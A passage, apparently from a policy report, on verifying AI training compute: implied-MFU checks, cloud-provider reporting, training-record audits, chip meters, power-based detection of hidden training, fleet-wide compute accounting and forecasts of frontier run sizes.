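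The chip-hours set a ceiling. At the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, 72 million chip-hours allow 2.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and no 16-bit run on these chips could have used more. Dividing the declared figure by the ceiling gives the MFU that the developer must have achieved:

**implied MFU = declared FLOP ÷ (chip-hours × 3,600 × peak rate) = (8 × 10²⁵) ÷ (2.56 × 10²⁶) ≈ 31%**

An MFU of 31% is believable, since Llama 3 405B averaged 34.5% over all its chip-hours and Beam averaged 12.8%. That doesn't show that the developer's figure is right, though. The same chips would have reached 10²⁶ at an MFU of 39%, and Meta reported 38 to 43% while Llama 3 was training. Chip-hours alone could rule out 10²⁶ only for a smaller run. A 16-bit run that used fewer than 28 million H100-hours would stay under 10²⁶ even at an MFU of 100%.

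If the developer really used 50 trillion tokens, the run would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at an MFU of 47%, which is high for a whole run but possible. An official with access to the finished model can count its parameters, but the model doesn't show how many tokens it was trained on, so the number of tokens is the easiest entry to falsify.

Electricity use doesn't help much here, because chips draw a lot of power even while they wait, so 90 GWh is consistent with either token count. But it can reveal larger discrepancies. If the IT equipment had used only 10 GWh, enough to run about 4,800 H100s at full load, the declared figure would be more than three times what those chips could do at peak.

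The comparison is also useless if both numbers come from the same source. If a developer calculated its figure from chip-hours and a utilization of 31%, as the EU's guidelines allow, the implied MFU will always be 31%. The official should therefore also ask for the parameters and tokens, and get the chip-hours directly from the cloud provider.

### An implied MFU of 5% or 90%

If the developer had declared 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same chip-hours, the implied MFU would be only 5%. The bill may cover more than the run, such as restarts, small experiments and time when the chips were reserved but idle. Reinforcement learning and very long texts also lower MFU, and Beam's training on its longest texts reached only 7.7%. The official may instead have used the wrong peak, since a run at 10% of the 16-bit peak is at 5% of the 8-bit peak.

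A breakdown of the chip-hours by job and training stage would test most of these explanations. If the main run's MFU is still 5%, the official should ask what else the chips were used for. At 35% MFU, they could have performed 9.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would leave 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained, almost enough to train a second model like the one in the table.

A declared 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would imply an MFU of 90%, which no large training run has been shown to reach, but this too can have an innocent explanation. The developer may have trained with 8-bit numbers, in which case the run reached an ordinary 45% of the 8-bit peak. The developer may instead have used the sparse peak from the chip's datasheet, which doubles the result, or counted all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. Or the official's list may leave out chips that the developer rented elsewhere.

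A developer may inflate its figure for a training run. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including declaring a job more times than it ran and submitting code full of calculations that the chips never performed. An official can search for duplicate jobs, but padded code is harder to detect because someone has to work out which calculations the training needed.

### Cloud providers as reporters

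In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers check their customers on behalf of governments, much as banks do. Providers already record which chips each customer rents and for how long so they can bill them, and customers would find it very hard to alter those records. Many providers also collect data on chip activity and network traffic to keep their clusters running. The traffic data shows which machines worked together, so a provider could often tell whether 50,000 chips trained one model or ten.

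Providers can't normally see a customer's code or data, so in the example the provider could confirm the 72 million chip-hours but not the 33 trillion tokens. Its measurements of chip activity also give only an upper limit on the run's compute, since some operations may have served another purpose.

*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to reach 10²⁶ operations. By the formula above, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10²⁶. A provider that looked only at customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss some runs above the threshold.

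A developer could also divide its training among several providers, so that none of them sees a reportable total. The paper therefore recommends that providers record how fast a customer uses compute, as well as how much. An unusually high rate would give officials a reason to ask other providers about that customer.

Reporting by providers needs the least new technology of the methods in this section, but it needs a law. The revoked 2023 executive order would have made American providers report large training runs by foreign customers, though not by domestic ones. A reporting law would do little to check figures from developers that own their chips, such as Google and Meta, because they would be reporting on themselves.

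### Saved training records

Saved records can test the number of tokens, which the provider can't see. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system of this kind:

1. At random moments, firmware (software built into the chip) pauses the chip and copies the part of the model in its memory. If the owner knew the moments in advance, it could swap in a different model just before each one.
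2. The firmware stores a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the copy. The developer keeps the copy itself.
3. The developer also keeps a transcript of the training, with the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints.
4. An inspector later picks chips at random, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes. The developer has to produce a transcript that leads to each copy, and the two sides re-run parts of it on a computer that both trust.

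Shavit's calculations assume about one snapshot per chip every ten days. In a 60-day run, each chip would save six snapshots on average, and only one chip in 400 would save none. A few of the 50,000 chips would therefore provide plenty of evidence about the declared run. Searching for an undeclared run takes more inspections, because most of the chips an inspector picks may not have been used for it.

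Re-running all of the training would take as much compute as the original run, so inspectors have to sample. If a tenth of the example's 1,000 segments were false, re-running 29 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. This would take about 3% of the run's compute, or 1,450 H100s for another 60 days.

A developer that wanted to hide 17 trillion tokens might need to forge only one segment. It could delete a third of the real segments and bridge the gap with the forged one, which 29 random checks would find only 3% of the time. But the forged segment would have to change the model far more than its neighbours do, so inspectors should also re-run the segments with the largest changes. *ReplayAudit* (2026) notes that proof-of-learning, the 2021 method that Shavit builds on, already prioritises large changes. The developer could instead leave out the start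 of the run and claim that training began later. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random numbers that an inspector can regenerate.

Researchers are still improving the method. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a version in which the developer publishes its hashes first, and a random number generated afterwards determines which segments the checker examines. The developer therefore can't prepare only those segments.

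Hardware noise makes two honest runs diverge, so the checker has to accept small differences, which a forger could exploit. *OVIG* (2026) reports that exact replay is hard to achieve with software optimized for speed, and that cryptographic proofs of training still require too much computation for routine use on large models. Other researchers have found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning checks. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data, so the developer can't commit to that data in advance. For a model like Beam, that could affect more than half of the compute.

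Developers already save checkpoints to recover from failures, so they could start keeping transcripts now. The random snapshots will take much longer, because they need firmware that the owner can't replace or switch off.

### Meters and signed receipts on chips

A chip could also count its own operations and sign the total. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists secure meters and counters that only go up among the parts such a system would need. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller design, in which each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. If someone opened the case, a separate tamper-detection system would erase the secret key needed for signing.

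The processors could combine their records into a single statement, for example that training a model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The official would learn that the developer was below the threshold without learning the exact figure, which companies would like to keep secret.

The meter and the law would have to count the same operations. If the example run recalculated all its intermediate results to save memory, the chips would execute about 1.07 × 10²⁶ operations for 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of necessary work. A simple operation counter would put the run above 10²⁶, although the developer's figure would be correct under a rule like the EU's, which leaves out repeated arithmetic. The receipt would also need to cover the software, so that someone could subtract the repeated operations.

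Nobody can rely on such receipts yet. O'Gara and colleagues name physical tampering, privacy and the long lead time for new hardware as open problems. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Sealed cases would also not cover the millions of chips already sold, unless someone retrofitted them.

### Why sensors outside the chip count FLOP badly

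An inspector who doesn't trust the chip can put a sensor on its power cable. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to compare the readings with a declared run:

- **Count active chip-hours** and assume that the developer used them efficiently. If the best achievable MFU is 40%, the example run explains 56 million of its 72 million chip-hours. The other 16 million could be hidden work or ordinary inefficiency.
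- **Estimate the operations executed** from the power readings, and limit how much repeated arithmetic the developer may claim.
- **Compare the pattern of power use** over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce.

The second way is very imprecise, although it sounds the most direct. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. A chip's power draw doesn't rise and fall in step with its utilization, and the chip also uses electricity for repeated arithmetic that MFU doesn't count.

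*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy per operation on A100s and found that it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the number format, but the values being multiplied also mattered. Multiplying zeros takes less energy because fewer transistors switch.

A cheater can exploit this. It runs the declared work as cheaply as possible and spends the saved energy on hidden work, so the total still looks honest. As a share of the machine's peak capacity, the most it could hide is

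**hidden share = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + s**

where *h* is the declared work's share of peak capacity, *r_high* and *r_low* are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, *r_hidden* is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and *s* allows for uncertainty about the power a chip draws without computing. The hidden work must also fit into the unused capacity, 1 − h if it uses the same number format.

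For 16-bit work on an A100, *r_high* is 2.19 picojoules, *r_low* is 1.10, *r_hidden* is 0.76 and *s* is about 0.17. If H100s behaved the same way, the example run, where *h* is 0.31, could hide work equal to 62% of peak capacity, or 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is twice the compute of the declared run.

This is an upper limit because it assumes that the cheater gets the most favorable value of every quantity at once, and that the hidden work is multiplying zeros, which would train nothing. But in an actual test, a cheating run hid 8-bit operations equal to 41% of the chip's 16-bit capacity while using the same energy as an honest run.

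Kimpson and colleagues lower the limit to 5.9% for an inspector who re-runs the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed, and can assume that the hidden work resembles a real language model and that the chip was never cold. However, no inspector can yet verify the clock speed independently. Even 5.9% of the example's capacity is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold.

### What the 2026 prototypes detected

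Sensors are much better at recognizing training than at measuring it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read the built-in counters of nine GPU models once a second. Their method suits cloud providers, whose customers control only their own software, but the chips' owner could falsify the readings unless the chips had secure hardware to prevent it.

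Both of these systems learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built one that learns only the declared work and flags anything else, so its designer doesn't need to anticipate every disguise. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, measured power at the entrance of the data centre instead, but tested this only on simulated readings.

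| Test | Ordinary work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari: built-in counters | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% false positives | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp: current probe | 97% accuracy | At least 99% caught for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson: current probe | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | All 188 hidden episodes caught |
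| Kimpson and colleagues: simulated site meter | At least 96% of training caught, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs caught over a day against the best disguise, with 0.1% false alarms |

Some ways of disguising a training run make it slower or less efficient. The four that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69%. To fool the simulated site meter, a developer had to vary the amount of work in each training step so much that small models needed about two to four times the compute to learn equally well.

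These error rates would produce many false alarms on a large cluster. One per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 5,700 an hour across 50,000 chips. An inspector could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips raising one at the same time, as a large training run should cause, but none of these studies tested that on a real cluster.

The operator could also sabotage Kimpson's system by running hidden training while the inspector records the declared work used to set the alarm level. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of those recordings, the system no longer detected one kind of hidden training. It still caught ordinary training, so testing it with ordinary training wouldn't have revealed the fault. Inspectors would need another way to make sure that the chips ran only the declared work during the recordings.

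In the example, the official already knows that the chips were training, so a sensor that detects training would mainly confirm the dates. The site meter might also help check the number of tokens. In each step of training, the chips compute together and then exchange results, and the meter picks up this rhythm, which repeats roughly once a second. If each step used 8 million tokens, training on 33 trillion tokens in 60 days would require a step every 1.26 seconds, and 50 trillion would require one every 0.83 seconds. The developer could still lie about the tokens per step, but re-running a saved segment would check that number. Kimpson and colleagues used the rhythm only to detect training, so someone would first have to show that a meter can count the steps of a real run.

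## Accounting for the rest of the fleet

Checking a declared run doesn't show what the developer's other chips were doing. The developer in the last section's example declared 50,000 H100s. If it had another 950,000, the official would also want to know whether any of them had trained a second model above the threshold. No single record can prove that a run didn't happen, so the developer has to account for all its chips, including the idle ones.

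Compute accounting does this with a balance:

**unexplained remainder = total chip-hours − verified uses − proven idle time**

If the remaining hours are too few for a run above the threshold, the official can rule one out without knowing how those hours were used. The entries below are invented.

| Entry | Chip-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| One million H100s for 90 days | 2,160 million | 100% |
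| Uses that an auditor has verified | 2,009 million | 93% |
| Idle time that inspectors have confirmed | 108 million | 5% |
| Unexplained remainder | 43 million | 2% |

At 40% MFU, 43 million chip-hours are enough for 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the official could rule out a hidden run above 10²⁶ FLOP but not one above 10²⁵.

The total number of active chip-hours is the easiest figure to establish. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring it with electricity meters on the equipment that powers each server, and point out that the industry already bills in chip-hours. For rented chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that the cloud provider add up the hours used by each customer's jobs and compare the sum with the hours it billed.

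Verified uses cause more trouble, because if an auditor assumes a high MFU to be safe when converting a job's FLOP to chip-hours, some of an inefficient developer's honest work stays in the remainder. Baker and colleagues would have the auditor use an MFU that the developer could achieve in practice, and help the developer reach it, perhaps with compensation. They describe an MFU of about 50% as already common in training. Beam's 21% and the 20% average at Nvidia suggest that many honest developers would fail a test set at that level.

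Some chips also do non-AI work, such as scientific simulations. The owner could move this work to ordinary processors, or the two sides could agree on a separate check for it. If the work isn't sensitive, inspectors could look at it.

### Two ways to clear a chip

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to show that a chip took no part in a large training run. One is to show that the chip couldn't have taken part. The other is for the operator to show that enough of the chip's hours went to something else.

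The first way excludes most ordinary processors and most GPUs made for personal computers. It might also exclude data centres with few AI chips, but developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore doubt that an agreement could safely exempt sites with hundreds or a few thousand chips.

They are more hopeful about dividing a large site into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod but only a slow link to the outside. This works because training and inference send very different amounts of data. If many pods trained a 400-billion-parameter model together, each would have to share about 800 GB of corrections to the parameters at every step, assuming 16-bit numbers. A pod that serves customers mostly sends text, which takes less than a megabyte a second even at 100,000 tokens a second. A limit between these two rates would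 let a chatbot work normally but make joint training impractically slow.

A pod of 128 H100s at 40% MFU would need more than six years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP by itself. Operators could build pods from existing network equipment within a year, according to Scher and Thiergart, and inspectors could check them with visits and cameras without seeing any code. But the link might be too slow for images and video, and advances in training across sites could weaken the limit.

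The second way is to classify the work the chip did during its hours of use. An auditor can re-run samples of the declared jobs, read the code, or use sensors trained to recognize the declared work and flag anything else, as Kimpson did. Petrie and colleagues hope that sealed chips could eventually certify that no model above a threshold was ever trained on them, without revealing what they were used for.

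Classification leaves a gap because arithmetic repeated to save memory has no declared use. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, this arithmetic makes up a third of the operations. Pods avoid the gap because the limit on a pod's outside link holds whatever its chips are calculating. An auditor would therefore do well to clear as much of the inference fleet as possible with pods and keep the detailed checks for chips that need fast connections. Anthropic spent 40% of its 2025 compute budget on serving customers, so this approach would still have left more than half of its fleet to classify.

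### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, proposed that frontier developers regularly publish how they use their compute and let outside auditors check the figures. It calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures and wants them as a first step towards deliberately slowing AI development.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says an auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see was used as the company claims and that the company has no other compute. Lifland argues that almost every restriction milder than switching the chips off depends on both checks. For example, a rule against using a new model inside the company for its first few months would be hard to enforce if the company had chips that nobody was monitoring.

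Dean and Larsen propose that the company log the GPU-hours, chips and user of every job in four kinds of work: R&D, inference for customers, inference for the company's own use, and monitoring of other jobs. For inference, the company would also record the model, the number of tokens and usually the transcript, unless it has promised not to keep a customer's data. For R&D, it would record the code and datasets, any AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs that this job started. An auditor could use these records to trace all the experiments an agent launched.

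The company then converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, separates work that makes AI more capable from work that doesn't, and estimates how much compute was idle. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented disclosures, one from a company developing AI at full speed and one from a company that has agreed to slow down:

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
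|---|---|---|
| Making AI more capable, including customer data used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Idle compute here means spare chips kept ready for failures, chips out of service, and new racks that haven't started work. It probably doesn't include chips that are assigned to a job but waiting, since a log of GPU-hours would count those hours as used. Even so, 7% could be low for a company that buys its own chips, since perhaps 20% of all chips ever sold were not yet running at the end of 2025. A developer that rents finished data centres would have fewer new racks to report.

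The company would publish a disclosure perhaps every two weeks. Each would explain the method, list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects the company had classified as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of that compute were in the wrong category, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project, though the auditor would still have to recognize it from the records.

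Dean and Larsen want the figures in a document that carries penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later move to financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully if they could be liable for false ones.

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes rules for the classification. Under these rules, doubtful cases count as improving capabilities, because wrongly excluding such work does more harm than wrongly including harmless work. Projects that use very little compute can be ignored. Classification matters a lot for a cap on capabilities research but less for finding a hidden run, since a misclassified job still has an entry that the auditor can examine.

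Idle compute can also make a rule impossible to follow. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier proposal from the same group, suggested that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish. These minimums add up to 95%, so a company with 7% of its compute idle couldn't meet both if idle chips counted in the total. Such a rule therefore has to specify whether they count.

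Dean and Larsen concede that their basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that further auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to misreport, but nobody has yet tried the system. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they write that they are not very confident in any given detail.

### What 6 or 7% could train

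Seven percent of a large fleet is a lot of compute. For a developer with one million H100-equivalents, the most that 7% could do in 90 days at 40% MFU is

**1,000,000 × 7% × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 40% × 7.78 million s ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP**

If inspectors can confirm that these chips were idle, they can remove the 7% from the balance. The 6% error could remain after the audit, and if it is a share of the whole fleet, it is nearly as large as the 7%.

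| Unexplained share of the fleet | H100-equivalents | 90 days at 40% MFU | 90 days at 10% MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 70,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 6% | 60,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3.2% | 32,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 0.32% | 3,200 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

An error of 6% could therefore hide a training run of almost twice the threshold in California and New York, or 19 times the EU's. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the error could hide at least one such model. To rule out a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% MFU, the auditor would have to reduce the error to about 3%. Ruling out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would require an error of about 0.3%, which is far more precise than anything the proposers expect.

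These figures are upper limits because they assume that all the unexplained hours belong to chips that could work together without a break. If every chip in the fleet were idle for 100 minutes a day, the idle time would also total 7%, but it would be much less useful for training than 70,000 idle chips in one building. An auditor should therefore ask for the remainder by site and by hour as well as in total.

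The auditor also has to add up the remainders over time. In a single two-week disclosure, 6% of the fleet amounts to 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well below 10²⁶, but the total over four consecutive disclosures is above it.

The accuracy the auditor needs depends on the size of the fleet. For a developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a 6% error is only 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days, so the auditor could rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. For a fleet of one million, the error would have to be no more than 3.2% to rule out the same run, and if that fleet grew to 2.5 million, no more than 1.3%. A legal standard written as a fixed percentage would therefore become weaker every year as fleets grew.

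An error of 6% could hide a complete training run, but it may be acceptable for Dean and Larsen's purpose, which is to slow research across a whole company. They suggest capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute. If the true share were 21%, the company would be well over the cap but still far below the 66% in their full-speed example.

Employees can reveal some of what the balance misses. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, including researchers and the staff who manage the clusters. They propose protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews in which employees check the company's declarations against what they know of their own work. Governments could introduce both with little preparation. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well these measures would work, because that depends on how many people know about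 a violation and how loyal they are.

### Chips in storage

Some chips have never run. Amazon, for example, has stored finished Nvidia racks near its sites. A developer with a similar stock could argue that the chips have nothing to do with training, but an overseer might reply that the developer could install them. Once installed, some 40,000 GB300s, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after 29 days at 40% MFU.

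But chips in storage are also the easiest to clear. Inspectors don't need to see any code, data or model, or estimate MFU. The 40,000 chips would fill about 560 racks, which inspectors could count, seal and watch with a camera. Scher and Thiergart think governments could arrange to verify a disconnected data centre in less than a year, using its power draw, information about its generators and perhaps thermal images.

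A seal doesn't stop anyone from using the chips later, so its value depends on how much warning it gives. The 560 racks would need about 79 MW of IT power, and installation at CoreWeave has taken from a few weeks to three months. Inspectors who checked the seals weekly would normally find a broken one well before a run could start, and at least a month before it could finish. They would still need the authority to act in that time.

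Spare chips in a working cluster are harder to account for than other idle chips because they could start work within minutes, even though a disclosure would put both in the same category. A developer that wanted to leave fewer chips unaccounted for could switch off some of its spares and let inspectors seal them, but it would then recover more slowly from failures.

### Idle chips under an international agreement

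Some proposed agreements would keep chips idle by default. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training above 10²² FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. If inspectors couldn't verify what chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

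Sixteen H100s running at 40% MFU would take five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit on unmonitored chips works well for enforcing the ban. It works less well for the lower threshold, because the same chips would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days.

A fleet-wide balance is of little use at these levels. A developer with one million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days with about 320 chips, or 0.03% of the fleet. A 6% error in the balance would amount to almost 190 times the treaty's limit over the same period. Pods don't solve the problem either, because a single pod of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven and a half months. The treaty therefore has to rely on monitoring chips individually and shutting down those inspectors can't monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect shutdown to remain reliable when monitoring is inconclusive, because an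 operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point.

David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres, because the technical tools aren't ready. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. On this view, governments could sign an agreement before compute accounting worked well, and better accounting would make the agreement less burdensome to keep.

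Researchers disagree about whether to start by allowing only inference with approved models, or by allowing some training and checking that it stays within limits. Limits on training are probably harder to verify, but Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the available effort into the inference-only option. Either option would still need an account of undeclared compute.

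### Secrecy and cost

A full account of a developer's chips would reveal much that its competitors want to know. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes the sceptics' case that countries would refuse any monitoring that might leak trade secrets, and that the technology for monitoring without leaks isn't yet robust. Scher and Thiergart accept that checking a register of jobs requires access to code, which governments might one day guard as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. They also point out that if the other side lets inspectors read the code, the inspectors can start work without waiting years for new hardware.

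Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* tries to avoid that choice. Devices on the network cables would record the data passing between machines. The records would stay in the building, and the inspecting country would receive only hashes of them, as in Shavit's system. The inspecting country could later pick records at random for an isolated on-site computer to check, and that computer would report only what both sides had agreed to disclose.

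Cankaya also thinks that totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, reveal little about whether a country is secretly developing or using AI in forbidden ways, so the system would record every job. If this is right, a balance in chip-hours can limit the size of a hidden run but can't replace checks on what the declared jobs were. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find its mistakes. One problem it raises is that a faulty chip can cause a false alarm by producing the same mismatch as cheating, so the two sides would need an agreed procedure for finding the cause before they accused each other.

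Cankaya expects monitoring to be acceptable only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it watches, and ideally less than 1%. At $3 million for a rack of 72 GB200s, one million H100-equivalents cost about $17 billion, so monitoring them could cost up to $1.7 billion, or $170 million at the lower target. At October's rental price for B200s, closing the same fleet for 90 days would lose about $5.2 billion in rent. If monitoring let the chips run for one extra month, the rent would cover even the $1.7 billion. A developer that currently faces neither monitoring nor closure would not get this saving.

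### Chips outside the account

A balance covers only the chips that officials know about. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents have a known corporate owner. About 1.1 million more are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of these owners probably have nothing to hide, but their chips make up 17% of the total, which is much larger than the error in any one developer's disclosure.

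The gap matters more as thresholds fall. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% MFU, that many chips would need more than nine months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP but 29 days to perform 10²⁵. They conclude that finding hidden sites would be the first part of an agreement to fail if dangerous models came to need less compute. Monitoring known sites would still work, but it would cost more because more sites would need monitoring.

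The main proposed remedy is to track new chips from the factory. There are few places to watch, because TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Tracking stops the number of missing chips from growing, though it doesn't find those already missing. If officials had tracked every chip sold in 2026, the same 3.4 million missing H100-equivalents would make up about 7% of a world stock of 45 million.

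## Forecasting frontier training from installed hardware

Laws and treaties last for years, so the people who write them need some idea of how large training runs will become. Developers rarely announce future runs, but they have to build data centres first, which outsiders can observe. Forecasters therefore start with hardware and work step by step to an estimate of the size of a single run.

### From a building site to a training run

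For one data centre, the calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the site's power capacity and opening date from satellite images, permits and company statements.
2. Divide the power by the watts that the expected chips need, which gives the number of chips installed and powered.
3. Multiply by the peak rate, the MFU and the length of the run.
4. Multiply by the busy share and the share of the site's work given to the run.

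Many forecasts omit the fourth step, which is equivalent to assuming that one run uses the whole site continuously. These forecasts therefore give an upper bound on the size of the run.

Epoch AI has estimated the capacity of the sites that have been, or will probably become, the largest AI data centre. The table covers some of them and adds the third step, assuming 16-bit numbers, 40% MFU and a 90-day run.

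| Site | Date | H100-equivalents | Ceiling for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (xAI) | September 2024 | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | December 2025 | 470,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | July 2026 | 1.1 million | 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Goodnight (Google) | October 2027, expected | 2.0 million | 6.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Hyperion (Meta) | January 2028, expected | 3.7 million | 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

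As of June 2026, the record had doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. That rate comes from only ten data points. When Epoch AI varied the capacities and dates within their likely errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

A list of building projects is a better guide to the size of the largest AI data center than the trend line, which would put it at about 3.6 million H100-equivalents in September 2027. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still listed Colossus 2 as the world's largest in November 2026, and Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. The next site on its list that would set a record is due to open in October, so the trend line would be about three times too high for September. Sites due to open over the following months should bring the record back towards the trend.

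The largest site also might not host the largest run. Colossus 2 has several users, including Anthropic, so no single run is likely to get all of it. A developer can also link several campuses to train one model, which would allow a larger run than any single site could support. Epoch AI describes this as uncommon and so far demonstrated only below frontier scale.

### How fast the hardware is growing

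Published growth rates differ partly because they measure different things, such as the growth of one developer's fleet or of the whole world's hardware. A forecaster who uses one in place of the other will soon be wrong by a large factor.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI compute | 3-fold | 2025 |
| AI compute sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Largest single site, by compute | 3.3-fold | August 2024 to mid-2026 |
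| OpenAI's compute | About 4-fold | 2024 and 2025 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | 2023 to late 2026 |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Its power capacity only tripled each year, and more efficient chips account for the rest of the growth in compute. Compute also grows faster than power at single sites, where the record for compute doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten.

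Older data show slower growth in the biggest machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers 2019 to 2025, found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year.

Spending has kept pace with expectations so far. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that the hyperscalers would invest $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and by its measure they invested $156.1 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027. One accurate quarterly projection is weak evidence about 2028, but spending showed no sign of slowing when Epoch AI published those figures in June.

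### When the leading developers run out of headroom

OpenAI's fleet has grown faster than the world's because the company took a larger share of the chips each year. Its share can't grow forever. Epoch AI refers to the compute that the leading developers don't yet use as their "headroom" and estimates how long it will last.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15 to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose that they have 20% between them, that their compute quadruples every year, and that the world's triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

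**share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ**

It reaches 40% after about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. From then on, the two companies can grow hardly any faster than the total, which depends on how many chips the industry makes. If Google, Meta and xAI also expand quickly, the two companies will reach that limit sooner.

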